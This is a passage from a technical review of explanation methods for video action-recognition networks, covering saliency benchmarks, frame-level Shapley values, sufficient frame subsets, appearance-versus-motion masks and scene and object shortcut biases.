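| Video SOS | 0.26 | 0.57 | 53% | 12% |
| Video LOCO | 0.24 | 0.66 | 37% | 16% |
| Video UP | 0.40 | 0.46 | 23% | 17% |
| AOSA | 0.35 | 0.58 | 23% | 14% |
| Saliency Tubes | 0.17 | 0.71 | 27% | 17% |
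| Grad-CAM | 0.20 | 0.69 | 10% | 15% |

Video LIME had the best deletion and insertion scores on all three networks, but its lead over Saliency Tubes on TPN was modest, and Saliency Tubes took less than five seconds per video. There is also reason to discount LIME's lead, because the researchers used the same kind of blur to compute the removal explanations and to score them. This gave LIME an advantage over the gradient methods, which never used the blur.

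A different method, Video RISE, came first on a third measure, average drop. This measure blurs the clip in a single pass, more heavily where the scores are lower, and records how much confidence the model loses. On TANet, the loss was 3% for Video RISE and 21% for Video LIME. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect that the measure favours certain shapes of map and do not take the result as proof that RISE is better.

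The highest pointing-game result in the study was 53%, for Video SOS. That is 16 hits in 30 videos, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The same method scored 40% on TANet and 27% on TimeSformer. Average IoU stayed below 20% for every method and network, even though the researchers chose the highlighting threshold that gave the best overlap.

### What overlap with a human box can show

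A faithful explanation can have low overlap with a box, because the box marks where a person sees the action, while an attribution is supposed to mark what the model used. In one REVEX example, labelled "cricket bowling", several methods gave the highest scores to the wicket, which is a good clue to cricket but lies outside the box around the bowler. Overlap can also be low when the model uses only a small part of what is inside the box. If a face is enough for the label, a map that highlights only the face is a hit in the pointing game but has a low IoU with a box around the whole body.

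Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that these measures are better for comparing networks than for comparing explanation methods, because the location of the evidence depends mainly on the network. Their results only partly support this. On the same network (TPN) and the same 30 videos, Grad-CAM had 3 hits and Video SOS had 16, so the difference must come from the methods.

High overlap doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model either. On UCF101, Hartley and colleagues counted a clip as correct if the average IoU over its 16 frames exceeded 0.5. Using the pixel-value threshold on R(2+1)D, marking the centre of each frame was wrong for 87.9% of clips, Grad-CAM for 85.4% and the colour-and-gradient version of SWAG-V for 70.0%. SWAG-V's lower error rate may come partly from its superpixels, which follow the outlines of people and objects whether or not the model relies on them.

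Overlap is most useful when someone knows where the evidence should be. If a medical model should respond to a surgical instrument but its maps keep highlighting the edge of the screen, it is worth removing the edge to see whether the label changes.

### When the replacement creates the effect

As with removed frames, hiding a region may lower the model's confidence because the replacement content makes the clip unlike anything in its training data. The same problem affects deletion and insertion scores, including those of gradient methods.

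REVEX contains some evidence that this happens with video models. When Gaya-Morey and colleagues filled regions with a plain colour such as black, the models could not identify the action, no matter which region was hidden. They chose blur for this reason, but give no scores for the comparison. Video UP, which blurs everything except one region, had the worst deletion and insertion scores on all three networks. Gaya-Morey and colleagues attribute this to clips unlike those the models were trained on. Another possible cause is that one region in 200 rarely contains enough evidence for a label, even for a model that copes well with blur.

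The usual solution is to choose less disruptive replacement content. Vasu and colleagues prefer blur to black or an average frame because blur keeps the broad colours and shapes, so the clip stays closer to the training data. Gaya-Morey and colleagues also fade the edges of hidden regions, since a sharp edge can look like a new object. Inpainting goes further and fills the hidden region with plausible content.

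But gentler replacements also remove less of the evidence. In the bottle clip, a blurred bottle is still visible as a smudge moving to the left. If the model relies on that movement, its confidence may hardly fall, and the bottle will get a low score even though it was decisive. No replacement avoids both problems completely, because the more natural the altered clip looks, the more evidence may remain in it.

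A control can at least show how large the first problem is. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest measuring how a model reacts to increasing amounts of random removal and accounting for this in the scores. Suppose that removing the 30% of pixels the map ranks highest lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.3, and removing a random 30% lowers it to 0.5. Random removal then accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6 fall, and only the remaining 0.2 counts in favour of the map.

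### Maps that survive random weights

A more basic objection is that some maps may depend very little on what the model has learned. Saha and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that networks with random weights can produce attribution maps similar to those of trained networks. To test a map, researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, compute the map again for the same clip and label, and compare the two maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing about hands or bottles, so if its map still highlights them, the highlight in the original map is no evidence that the trained model used them.

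Such a result is plausible because even random kernels respond more strongly to an edge or a moving object than to a blank wall. In many clips, people also expect the explanation to show the moving object, so a map that fails the test can look especially convincing.

Hartley and colleagues ran a related comparison on R(2+1)D, though without randomising any weights. While choosing a gradient method for SWAG-V, they also scored the superpixels with a Sobel filter, which finds edges without using the model. Plain gradients had a deletion score of 0.188 and an insertion score of 0.302. The edge filter had 0.162 and 0.298, which is better on deletion and about the same on insertion. Guided backpropagation beat the filter on both, with 0.113 and 0.371, which suggests that its maps contain more than edges. But it discards negative values whatever the weights are, and this may account for some of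 the tidy appearance of its maps. A randomisation test would be needed to show how much.

A trained model's map can be correct even if it resembles a random network's map. The model may rely on the moving hand, and the random network's map may highlight the hand for other reasons. But showing that the trained model relies on the hand requires separate evidence, such as how its output changes when the hand is hidden.

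Removal methods should be less vulnerable. A random network will normally give low confidence to each of 400 labels, and hiding a region will change little, so the scores should be close to zero. However, REVEX stretches the colours of each map over the full range, which would make tiny random differences look as vivid as large ones. STEP has a similar weakness, because its area term pushes the mask towards the permitted size even when no part of the clip supports the label. Readers therefore need to see the confidence values along with the map.

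## Finding the frames a decision rests on

Scoring whole frames is simpler than scoring pixels, because a clip of 16 frames has only 16 parts, and the scores show when in the clip the evidence appears. People who ask which frames mattered may want to know how much each frame contributed to the label, or whether a frame is necessary, meaning that removing it alone changes the label. They may also want a sufficient set, a group of frames from which the model still predicts the same label when all the others are removed.

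The answers can differ even for a very short clip. In an invented three-frame version of the bottle clip, frames 1 and 2 are near-duplicates that show the bottle on the right at the start, and frame 3 shows it on the left at the end. The model's confidence in "pushing something from right to left" is 0.9 if the model receives frame 3 and at least one of the others, and 0 otherwise.

| Frame | Credit (Shapley value) | Confidence without this frame | Smallest sufficient set with this frame |
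|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.9 | {1, 3} |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.9 | {2, 3} |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | {1, 3} and {2, 3} |

Only frame 3 is necessary. One of the two start frames must be present, but neither is necessary because either can replace the other. Extra frames often lower a real model's confidence. If they never did, a frame would be necessary exactly when every sufficient set contained it.

### Dividing the credit

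Shapley values, which Video Kernel-SHAP approximates for regions, can also score frames. They come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a reward among players who earned it together. Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, treated the frames of a clip as the players and the score of a label as the reward. For n frames, the value of frame i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ], summed over all sets S of frames without i

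Here f(S) is the model's score when it receives only the frames in S, in their original order, and |S| is the number of frames in S. If frames are added one at a time, with every order equally likely, the first bracket is the probability that exactly the frames in S are added before frame i. The second bracket is the change in the score when frame i is added to S.

In the example, frame 1 raises the confidence only when it is added to the set {3}, from 0 to 0.9. That set has a weight of 1/6, so frame 1 gets 0.15, as does frame 2. Frame 3 raises the confidence by 0.9 when it is added to {1}, {2} or {1, 2}, which have weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so it gets 0.6.

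Price and Damen's case for this formula is that no other one meets three conditions of fairness:

- The values add up to the difference between the score for the whole clip and the score for no frames at all.
- Two frames that always add the same amount get the same value.
- If a frame always adds at least as much to one label's score as to another's, its value for that label is at least as high.

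These conditions determine how to divide the score once f(S) is known for every set, but they don't ensure that f(S) is a sensible measurement when frames are missing. Most video models accept only a fixed number of frames, so a model that expects three has no output for the set {1, 3}. Price and Damen decided against filling the gap with an average frame or a copy of a neighbouring one, because the choice of filler strongly affects the values and models can respond uncharacteristically to clips with duplicated frames.

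They used models that accept clips of varying length instead. One of their two models averages its scores over the frames, so it can take any number. The other was the ordered network of Zhou and colleagues. For this one, they trained eight small classifiers on the network's frame features, one for each length from one frame to eight, and averaged over lengths and over all selections of each length. The score for frames 1 and 3, for example, is

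f({1, 3}) = ½ · [ ½ · (f₁(1) + f₁(3)) + f₂(1, 3) ]

where f₁ and f₂ are the classifiers for one and two frames. Wijayasingha (2026), in *MoCKEFA*, objects that the resulting values explain this new model and not the original one. The objection has less force if the new model also makes the predictions, as it does in Price and Damen's experiments, but it rules the method out for anyone who needs to explain a fixed-length model already in use.

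The experiments used Something-Something v2, with eight frames per clip. On average, four of the eight lowered the score of the correct label. Discarding the four lowest-ranked frames raised the ordered network's accuracy by 20%. Ranking the frames with Grad-CAM instead raised it by 8%, and ranking them with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, raised it by 7%. The 20% gain shows that a frame can count against the correct label, but it can't be obtained in practice because the ranking requires knowing that label.

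The values also varied sensibly between labels. For "plugging something into something", the highest values went to the later frames, which distinguish the action from plugging something in and pulling it right out. When a model gets a clip wrong, Price and Damen subtract each frame's value for the predicted label from its value for the correct one to see which label each frame favoured.

Exact values require a score for every possible set of frames. For 16 frames, this took about seven seconds per clip with the ordered network, and it was this fast only because the sets went through the small classifiers instead of the whole network. For a clip of 49 frames, sampling reduced the number of evaluations from about 10¹⁴ to 49,000.

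### Credit among near-duplicates

Testing frames in every combination reduces the problem of near-duplicates but doesn't remove it. Suppose the bottle clip has n start frames, any one of which is enough together with the end frame. The end frame adds 0.9 unless it is added first, so its value averaged over all orders is 0.9 · n/(n + 1), and the start frames share the remaining 0.9/(n + 1). With nine start frames, the end frame gets 0.81 and each start frame gets 0.01, even though the prediction depends on the start of the action as much as the end. Price and Damen acknowledge the underlying limitation that their implementation scores similar frames independently.

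The effect should be larger for VideoLLMs, which can take in more than a hundred frames. In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) estimated Shapley values for six models on multiple-choice questions, with both frames and words as players. In one test, VideoLLaMA3 received up to 180 frames per question on 50 questions from EgoSchema, a collection of first-person videos. They compared the average size of the values for frames, question words and answer words, which had shares of 0.14, 0.40 and 0.46. Pollard and Wray conclude that models under-use video, but duplication alone could explain part of this gap.

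Their accuracy test avoids the problem because it removes all the frames at once. VideoLLaMA3 answered 70% of the questions correctly with the full input, 44% without the video, 64% without the question and 22% without the answer options. Guessing would give 20%. By this measure, the video mattered much more than the question. It also mattered more when they summed the values over all frames and words instead of averaging them (0.30 for the video against 0.14 for the question).

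Pollard and Wray also found that frames with extremely similar content could get very different values. Frames that always add the same amount must get equal values, so the model may be responding to small differences in the frames' content or to their positions, or the estimates may be noisy. Noise is a real possibility with hundreds of frames and 5,000 sampled combinations.

One remedy is to score groups of frames. If frames 1 and 2 of the bottle clip count as one player, the start and the end get 0.45 each, which better describes what the output depends on. Wijayasingha's *MoCKEFA* forms such groups using the model's output. The algorithm takes the first two frames and replaces both with whichever one changes the output less. It then extends the group one frame at a time until the label's margin over the closest competing labels shrinks by more than a threshold, and starts a new group.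 Each group is represented by one keyframe.

At the loosest threshold, this reduced UCF101 clips to 3.7 keyframes on average, and 98% of the shortened clips kept their original label. On Something-Something v2, with V-JEPA 2 as the model, the average was 5.9 keyframes, and 89% of clips kept their original label. For the other 11%, the Shapley values would explain a shortened clip that the model labels differently from the original.

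### Searching for sufficient sets

A list of sufficient sets avoids dividing credit altogether. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a search for such sets in text, images and DNA sequences. Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, a single-author preprint from October, adapts it to the frames of a clip. The search has three steps:

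1. **Remove frames one by one.** Try removing each remaining frame, and discard the one whose absence leaves the label's confidence highest. Repeat until no frames are left. This ranks the frames, with the most important ones removed last.
2. **Rebuild.** Put the frames back in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the confidence is close enough to that of the full clip. The frames put back form a sufficient set.
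3. **Repeat on what remains.** Take this set out of the clip and apply the first two steps to the other frames. Stop when the remaining frames no longer support the label by themselves.

"Close enough" means that the relative drop in confidence is no larger than a threshold τ:

(p(V) − p(S)) / p(V) ≤ τ

where p(V) is the confidence for the full clip and p(S) the confidence for the set. If p(V) is 0.9 and τ is 0.1, a set needs a confidence of at least 0.81. Carter and colleagues used a fixed minimum confidence instead. Wijayasingha chose a relative drop because it carries over more easily between models and datasets.

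The search removes every frame before putting some back because, as Carter and colleagues explain, confidence can dip during removal and recover later. A search that stopped at the first dip could return a larger set than necessary. They also prefer removing features to building up from nothing, since removal tests each feature in the presence of the others. In the bottle clip, no single frame raises the confidence above 0, so a search that started from nothing would have no basis for choosing among them.

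In that clip, removing frame 1 or frame 2 leaves the confidence at 0.9, while removing frame 3 reduces it to 0. Suppose the search breaks the tie by discarding frame 1. Removing either frame 2 or frame 3 now reduces the confidence to 0, so the search removes these two last. Rebuilding puts both back, the confidence returns to 0.9, and {2, 3} is the first sufficient set. Only frame 1 remains for the next round, and it doesn't support the label by itself, so the search ends.

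The search never finds {1, 3}, because its sets must be disjoint and frame 3 is already in {2, 3}. A reader who sees only {2, 3} might conclude that frame 1 is irrelevant, although a different tie-break would have returned {1, 3} instead. Carter and colleagues require disjoint sets to keep the computation manageable and the list short enough to read, but the search can then return far fewer sets than there are ways the model could reach the label.

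For the same reason, a "complete" collection is one whose removal leaves too little evidence for the label, though it may not contain every sufficient set. Wijayasingha's definition is stronger and requires that no set of frames outside the collection preserve the decision. The search as described does not guarantee this, because it stops after testing the remaining frames together. If some of them lower the confidence, as in Price and Damen's clips, a smaller selection of them could still be sufficient.

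Wijayasingha gives a figure of 135 model evaluations for a 16-frame clip. This equals 16 + 15 + … + 2, the number needed for one full round of removal. Further rounds would need more. For example, if the first set has two frames, ranking the other 14 takes another 104 evaluations.

### Filling gaps with retained frames

The search keeps the clip at its original length by forward-filling, which puts the nearest earlier retained frame into each gap. If there is no earlier one, the nearest later frame takes its place. Suppose a search keeps only frames 3 and 12 of a 16-frame clip. The model then receives eleven copies of frame 3 followed by five copies of frame 12, which is a still picture with one sudden change. (Other tests freeze frames deliberately to take the motion out.)

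Wijayasingha compared ways of filling gaps by measuring how far they shifted the model's label probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. These are the results in units of 10⁻⁴:

| Replacement | MC3-18 on UCF101 | V-JEPA 2 on Something-Something v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest earlier frame | 3.6 | 107.6 |
| Nearest later frame | 3.7 | 116.3 |
| Blend of neighbouring frames | 4.2 | 143.6 |
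| Average of the retained frames | 10.9 | 187.4 |
| Black frame | 10.6 | 189.7 |

Replacing removed frames with retained ones clearly disturbs the output less than replacing them with black or average frames. It is less clear whether earlier or later retained frames work better, though later ones did slightly better in *MoCKEFA*, which also tested V-JEPA 2 on Something-Something v2. On that dataset, even the best method shifted the output about 30 times as much as on UCF101. The models also differed, but a larger shift is what one would expect if stopping the motion matters more for actions that depend on it.

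As with blur, a small shift may only mean that the filler left some evidence in the video. Wijayasingha avoids video-generating models because a good one could reconstruct the bottle's path from the frames before and after the gap. Forward-filling can't bring back a removed frame, but it keeps retained frames on screen longer, which may be partly why a set is sufficient.

### Tests on four models

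Wijayasingha tested the search on two small convolutional networks, MC3-18 and R3D-18, using the UCF101 test set. Wijayasingha also tested it on two transformers, V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer, using six clips per class from Something-Something v2. The main measure was the insertion score, computed here over whole frames instead of pixels.

| Model | Sufficient Frame Subsets | Best competing method | Sampled Shapley values | Random order |
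|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC3-18 | 0.76 | 0.74 (Grad-CAM) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| R3D-18 | 0.70 | 0.60 (integrated gradients) | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.78 | 0.60 (representative frames) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| TimeSformer | 0.66 | 0.50 (representative frames) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The search did best on all four models, but the insertion test favours it because the search optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. At each size, the removal step keeps the frames that leave the confidence highest, and the insertion curve plots the confidence for those same sets, presumably with the same filling. A deletion test would be more independent, because the search doesn't choose its top frames by how much removing them lowers the confidence.

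The competing methods were also weak. On both transformers, the best of them picks visually representative frames with a separate image model and never uses the video model. The Shapley values did no better than random order on any of the four models, which is suspicious because they measure each frame's effect on the same confidence that the test records. In *MoCKEFA*, frame-by-frame Shapley values computed with a different approximation beat random order on both datasets, so poor sampling is a more likely cause of the failure than a flaw in Shapley values themselves.

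Another test compared the first sufficient set with the same number of top-ranked frames from each rival method, and measured the relative drop in confidence. For MC3-18 the average drop was −0.41, so confidence rose on average when the model saw only the chosen frames. Clips with low initial confidence can dominate this average, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as −7. The results for V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer are identical to four decimal places for all eight methods. Two different models are very unlikely to produce this by chance, so at least one row is probably a copying error, and neither is reliable evidence until someone has checked them.

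The same problem affects the results for different thresholds. As the threshold τ rises from 0 to 0.5, the average size of a set for V-JEPA 2 falls from 4.8 frames to 2.5, and the preprint gives exactly the same six averages for R3D-18 on the other dataset. If the figures for V-JEPA 2 are right, fewer than five of its 16 frames are typically enough to match the confidence of the whole clip. Wijayasingha chose a threshold of 0.1 and describes the choice as subjective. Accuracy hardly changes with the threshold for any model, but this is weak evidence for the sets because the search selects frames that preserve the predicted label, correct or not.

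MC3-18 needed only 1.1 frames on average at the chosen threshold, so it can recognise most UCF101 actions from a single frozen frame. It classified only 20% of "handstand walking" clips correctly, and nearly 30% of its mistakes on them were "handstand pushup", perhaps because one frame can't show whether the person is moving along the floor. The frames that were sufficient for the wrong label showed much the same poses as those for real handstand pushups.

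V-JEPA 2 had an average of 3.6 disjoint sets per clip and an accuracy of 67%, while TimeSformer had 1.9 and 48%. Wijayasingha suggests that models with a larger number of sufficient sets perform better because they are more robust. However, V-JEPA 2 received 16 frames per clip and TimeSformer received 8, so V-JEPA 2 had room for more sets. The evidence from still images is much more convincing. Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, searched 50,000 images for disjoint sufficient regions. The classifier was right on 54% of the images with one such region and on 94% of those with ten or more.

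### Enough for the label, but perhaps not used

A sufficient set shows what the model does when it receives only those frames plus filler, but it doesn't show that the model's decision on the whole clip depended on them. In one of Wijayasingha's examples, a clip from Something-Something v2, a person pretends to put an object into a backpack and then takes it back. V-JEPA 2 labelled the clip "stuffing something into something" and gave the correct label a probability of 0.09. A search for frames that support the correct label returned a set that included the moment when the person takes the object back. With these frames alone, the probability of the correct label rose to 0.91.

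These frames are more than enough for the correct label, yet they did not determine the model's decision on the full clip. Wijayasingha thinks the model overlooked the later frames. The model may instead have taken them into account but given more weight to the rest of the clip, and the sets can't show which explanation is correct.

A sufficient set may also reflect a model's quirks more than the action. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) reports that image classifiers can remain confident when 95% of an image is masked and people see nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. Whole frames are easier to interpret, but the sets still depend on the model. When Wijayasingha gave R3D-18 the frames selected for MC3-18, accuracy fell modestly. It fell much further when MC3-18 received the frames selected for R3D-18. Presenting such frames as the ones that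 define the action would therefore be a mistake.

Even a perfect table of confidences for every combination of frames would not show which frames a model used. Suppose that model A takes the bottle's starting position from frame 1 and uses frame 2 only if frame 1 is missing, while model B averages the positions in the two frames. Both could match the confidences in the three-frame example exactly, and they would then have the same Shapley values, necessary frame and sufficient sets. The set {2, 3} is sufficient for both models, but model A doesn't use frame 2 when it has the whole clip. One way to tell the models apart is to keep frame 1 and replace frame 2 with a picture of the bottle already on the left. Model A's confidence would stay at 0.9, while model B's would probably fall.

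## Telling appearance from motion, in a clip and in a dataset

When a heat map highlights the hand in the bottle clip, the model may have relied on how the hand looks or on how it moves. Vasu and colleagues show why this matters with the example of a kitchen robot that has to recognise "put down plate". A model that relies on the plate's appearance is likely to fail when a hand covers the plate or a flat lid takes its place, while one that relies on the downward movement is likely to fail when the person lowers something else. The two models could have the same accuracy and even the same heat map.

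### One mask for pixels and one for frames

Vasu and colleagues search for two masks at once and leave the model unchanged. The appearance mask works like STEP's, with values from 0 (blurred) to 1 (sharp). The motion mask has one value per frame. Frames with values above 0.5 stay, and a copy of the nearest remaining frame replaces each of the others, so the picture freezes.

In one example, a model labels an eight-frame clip "pour water". The motion mask keeps only frames 3 and 6 (counting from 0), in which a hand works the tap above a pot. Under the nearest-frame rule, the model receives five copies of frame 3 followed by three copies of frame 6.

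The models for kitchen videos have two outputs, a noun such as "plate" and a verb such as "put down". The search takes 500 steps to make this sum as small as possible:

−log p(noun) − log p(verb) + area terms + smoothness term + separation term

The idea is that the noun should shape the appearance mask and the verb the motion mask. The separation term is the average, over all positions and frames, of

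Mₐ(t, i, j) · (1 − Mₘ(t))

where Mₐ is the appearance mask and Mₘ the motion mask. If frame t is frozen (Mₘ = 0) and its appearance values average 0.4, it contributes 0.4. If the frame stays (Mₘ = 1), it contributes nothing. Without this term, the appearance mask could highlight pixels in a frozen frame, which the model never receives.

Labels in Something-Something v2, such as "pushing something from left to right", don't split into a noun and a verb. For this dataset, the search uses the probability of the single label and adds the term 1 − cos(Mₘ, flow), where Mₘ is the motion mask and "flow" lists the amount of optical flow in each frame. The term is 0 when the two are proportional.

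### Results on three datasets

Vasu and colleagues compared their masks with several baselines, including STEP with an added frame mask. The results below are for TSM, a convolutional network. EGTEA Gaze+, like EPIC-Kitchens-55, is a set of first-person kitchen videos. "Label kept" is the share of clips that keep their label when only the frames chosen by the motion mask remain. "Label lost" is the share that change their label when those frames are removed.

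| Dataset | Method | Pixels kept | Frames kept | Motion deletion score | Label kept | Label lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Two masks | 10.3% | 24.5% | 0.21 | 98% | 62% |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | STEP with frame mask | 70.2% | 89.8% | 0.62 | 65% | 21% |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Two masks | 12.4% | 37.9% | 0.25 | 99% | 82% |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | STEP with frame mask | 60.6% | 81.8% | 0.79 | 96% | 12% |
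| Something-Something v2 | Two masks | 22.8% | 22.1% | 0.11 | 13% | 62% |
| Something-Something v2 | STEP with frame mask | 79.3% | 86.7% | 0.44 | 93% | 61% |

On the kitchen videos, the chosen frames are nearly always enough to preserve the label, and removing them usually changes it. On Something-Something v2, where order matters most, the chosen frames preserve the label in only 13% of clips (41% with the transformer TimeSformer), so the motion mask misses much of the evidence. The deletion score is low, but Vasu and colleagues warn that a low deletion score alone is not evidence of a good explanation. When they made the separation term very weak, the motion mask almost vanished and the deletion score fell close to zero.

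They describe their masks as roughly five times sparser than the strongest baseline. The appearance masks keep 3.5 to 6.4 times fewer pixels than ordinary STEP, which puts them at a disadvantage on insertion scores, since those favour larger masks. Separating appearance and motion accounts for only part of the reduction. On EPIC-Kitchens-55, a single-mask version of the new method keeps 21.1% of the pixels, less than a third of STEP's share, and using two masks halves that. The rest of the reduction probably comes from the area term, which doesn't penalise small masks.

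The two masks are also not fully separate. On 200 EGTEA clips, Vasu and colleagues measured the size of the noun and verb outputs' gradients on each mask at the end of the search. For the appearance mask, the verb's gradient was 0.85 times the noun's in the median clip. For the motion mask, the noun's gradient was 1.23 times the verb's. Both ratios would be 0 if the masks were completely separate. The ratios may overstate the problem, because the intended output's gradient, which is the denominator, can be close to zero once a search has succeeded. Still, using separate noun and verb outputs seems to help only modestly. Replacing them with one combined confidence worsened the motion deletion score from 0.234 to 0.285 on 50 clips.

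### Is a frame that matters when frozen evidence of motion?

Freezing a frame removes its movement, but also anything that only that frame shows. If someone freezes the last frames of the bottle clip, the bottle never appears on the left. A model that only compares the first and last pictures would then stop predicting the label, just as a model that follows the movement would. In the "pour water" example, the motion mask kept two still pictures and a jump between them, which is little movement.

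The tests on Something-Something v2 also suggest that the motion mask doesn't necessarily select the frames with the most movement. With the optical-flow term, the mask had a correlation of 0.37 with the amount of movement in each frame. Without the term, the correlation on the same 50 clips was −0.21, so the search tended to choose frames with slightly less movement than the others. The model may still have used motion, since the amount of flow includes camera shake and doesn't measure direction, and a still frame at the end may show how an action turned out. But the motion mask is best read as showing when evidence of any kind appears.

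Vasu and colleagues noticed that for clips labelled "wash", the motion mask kept an average of 0.8 frames out of eight, while the model was about 90% confident. The average comes from only five clips, but they suspect that the model recognises washing by the sink and the running water. To check, they suggest freezing the whole clip on its most highlighted frame. If they are right, the model's confidence should remain largely intact. Another test is to keep the appearance and change the path of the movement.

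### Static and dynamic channels

If the suspicion about "wash" is correct, it applies to the trained model and not just to five decisions. In *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) look for such preferences inside a network. They call information static if it can come from a single frame and dynamic if it requires several. Dynamic information includes more than motion, since a flashing light changes over time without moving.

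For action recognition, the method has three steps:

1. **Make pairs of videos.** A static pair consists of two copies of a video in the same artificial style, with their frames shuffled. A dynamic pair shows the video in its original order in two different styles, which changes colours and textures but not movement.
2. **Run both videos through the model.** Average the output of each channel (one of the feature maps in a layer) to get a single number per video.
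3. **Correlate the numbers across many pairs.** A high correlation for static pairs means that the channel responds to something that survives shuffling. A high correlation for dynamic pairs means that it responds to something that survives restyling.

A channel counts as static if only its static correlation exceeds 0.5, and as dynamic if only its dynamic correlation does. It is joint if both exceed 0.5 and residual if neither does.

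Kowal and colleagues also calculate a static and a dynamic share for each layer. With S for the average correlation over the layer's channels, the static share is

exp(S_static) / (exp(S_static) + exp(S_dynamic) + exp(S_identical))

where S_identical is the correlation for two identical videos, which is always 1. Correlations of 0.8 and 0.5 give a static share of 34% and a dynamic share of 25%. Although the result is expressed as a percentage of channels, it isn't a count. A layer with a static correlation of 1 and a dynamic correlation of 0 would still have a dynamic share of 16%. The shares are therefore useful for comparing layers or models, but not as absolute amounts.

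Most of the models that Kowal and colleagues examined relied more on static than on dynamic information. The exceptions were two-stream networks with connections between the streams. Most models reached their final balance between the two kinds of information during the first half of training. Kowal and colleagues also found a static bias in Diving48, a dataset of 48 types of competition dive that researchers had assumed required dynamic information. They identified Something-Something v2 as a better test of dynamic information.

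Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that restyling a video leaves the shapes of people and objects largely visible, which is a weakness of the method. A channel that responds to a person's outline, moving or not, could have a high correlation for both kinds of pair and count as joint. The analysis also does not show that a decision used a particular channel. Their training method, StaticDropout, provides some evidence on this. It finds the static channels and switches them off every few iterations, which can improve accuracy on datasets that require dynamic information.

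### Shuffling, reversing and other changes to the clip

A simpler way to find out what a model relies on is to change the clips and see whether its answers change. Each change preserves some information and destroys some:

| Change | What stays | What is lost or altered |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the frames | every single frame | order and smooth movement |
| Reverse the frames | every single frame, smooth movement | the direction of time |
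| Drop some frames | the other frames, in order | apparent speed, anything only the dropped frames show |
| Freeze on one frame | that frame | all movement and all other frames |
| Restyle the video | movement and most outlines | colour and texture |
| Move noise along the optical flow | movement | the look of every frame |

The last test is the reverse of freezing: it removes appearance and keeps motion. *Disentangling Visual Concepts Across Space and Time* (Kowal, 2025) describes a dataset made this way. Each video starts as an image of random noise, which is then shifted according to the optical flow between neighbouring frames of a real video. Any single frame looks like noise, but the action becomes visible when the video plays. A model that recognises the action must therefore be using motion.

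If a clip's label stays the same after its frames are shuffled, the label did not depend on their order. A changed label is harder to interpret, because shuffling also creates unnatural jumps between frames. Reversing the clip avoids most of these jumps, and for some actions the correct new label is known. For example, "opening" should become "closing". Reversal is not a useful test for symmetrical actions such as waving, which look much the same in both directions.

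A model that does well on one temporal task may not do well on another. Kowal describes an early study that compared types of network on three tasks: telling whether a video runs forwards or backwards, choosing the frame that comes next, and recognising actions in Something-Something v2. Recurrent networks were better at the first task, and 3D convolutional networks were better at the other two.

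### Scenes and objects as shortcuts

A model has little reason to learn movement if something easier predicts the label. Research on this problem first concentrated on scenes. The creators of Diving48 measured the scene bias of a dataset as

log(accuracy of a classifier that knows only the scene / accuracy of guessing)

With 100 equally common actions, guessing is right 1% of the time. A scene classifier that is right 20% of the time is right 20 times as often, so the bias is log 20, or about 3.0. If the scene doesn't help identify the action, the bias is log 1, or 0. According to Kowal, this measure showed a large bias in Kinetics and UCF101 and a much lower one in Diving48, where all the clips have similar surroundings. The low scene bias in Diving48 is compatible with the static bias that Kowal and colleagues found there, since one frame of the diver's body may be enough to identify the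 dive even if the pool is not.

Choi and colleagues (2019) tried to remove scene bias during training. They used a person detector to mask out the people in a video, and trained the model to make uncertain action predictions when only the scene was visible.

More recent work looks at objects. If most training clips with drawers show someone closing them, a model can recognise the drawer and answer "closing" without following the movement. *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this with verb-object pairs. Its main dataset, derived mostly from Something-Something v2, has 161 verbs and 248 objects but covers only 12.8% of the possible pairs. Some test clips show pairs that never occur in training, although the verb and the object each do.

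In a controlled experiment, a model based on CLIP, an image-and-text model, was trained on clips in which each verb went with one particular object, then tested on clips that broke this pattern. It still recognised the objects, but its accuracy on verbs fell below chance. A model that had learned nothing about verbs would score at about chance, so the objects must have led this one to the wrong verbs. The same thing happened with a network that started from random weights, so CLIP's earlier training on images can't be the only cause.

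On the full dataset, Ahn and colleagues examined the wrong predictions that an existing method, C2C, made for new pairs. Early in training, 53% of these predictions were pairs from the training set, and by the end 63% were. If the errors were spread evenly over all pairs, at most about 13% would be training pairs. This is too low a baseline because many of the missing pairs make no sense, so the increase during training is more informative than the comparison with this baseline. C2C's verb features for a clip and its reversed version also had a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 would mean that they pointed in exactly the same direction.

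The paper's own training method, RCORE, pastes objects from one clip into the moving parts of another to create missing verb-object pairs. It also penalises the model for giving a clip and its reversed version similar verb features, and for being confident about shuffled frames. Verb accuracy on new pairs rose from 54.4% to 59.0% with CLIP, and from 63.3% to 66.7% with InternVideo2, a model already trained on video.

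Shuffling also lowered accuracy more for RCORE than for C2C, which Ahn and colleagues take as evidence that the verb features now depend on time. But RCORE trains the model to be unsure about shuffled clips, so a larger drop is to be expected. Stronger evidence of this dependence is that the penalties on reversed and shuffled clips, used without the pasted objects, raised verb accuracy on new pairs by 3.5 percentage points.

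### Directional motion blindness

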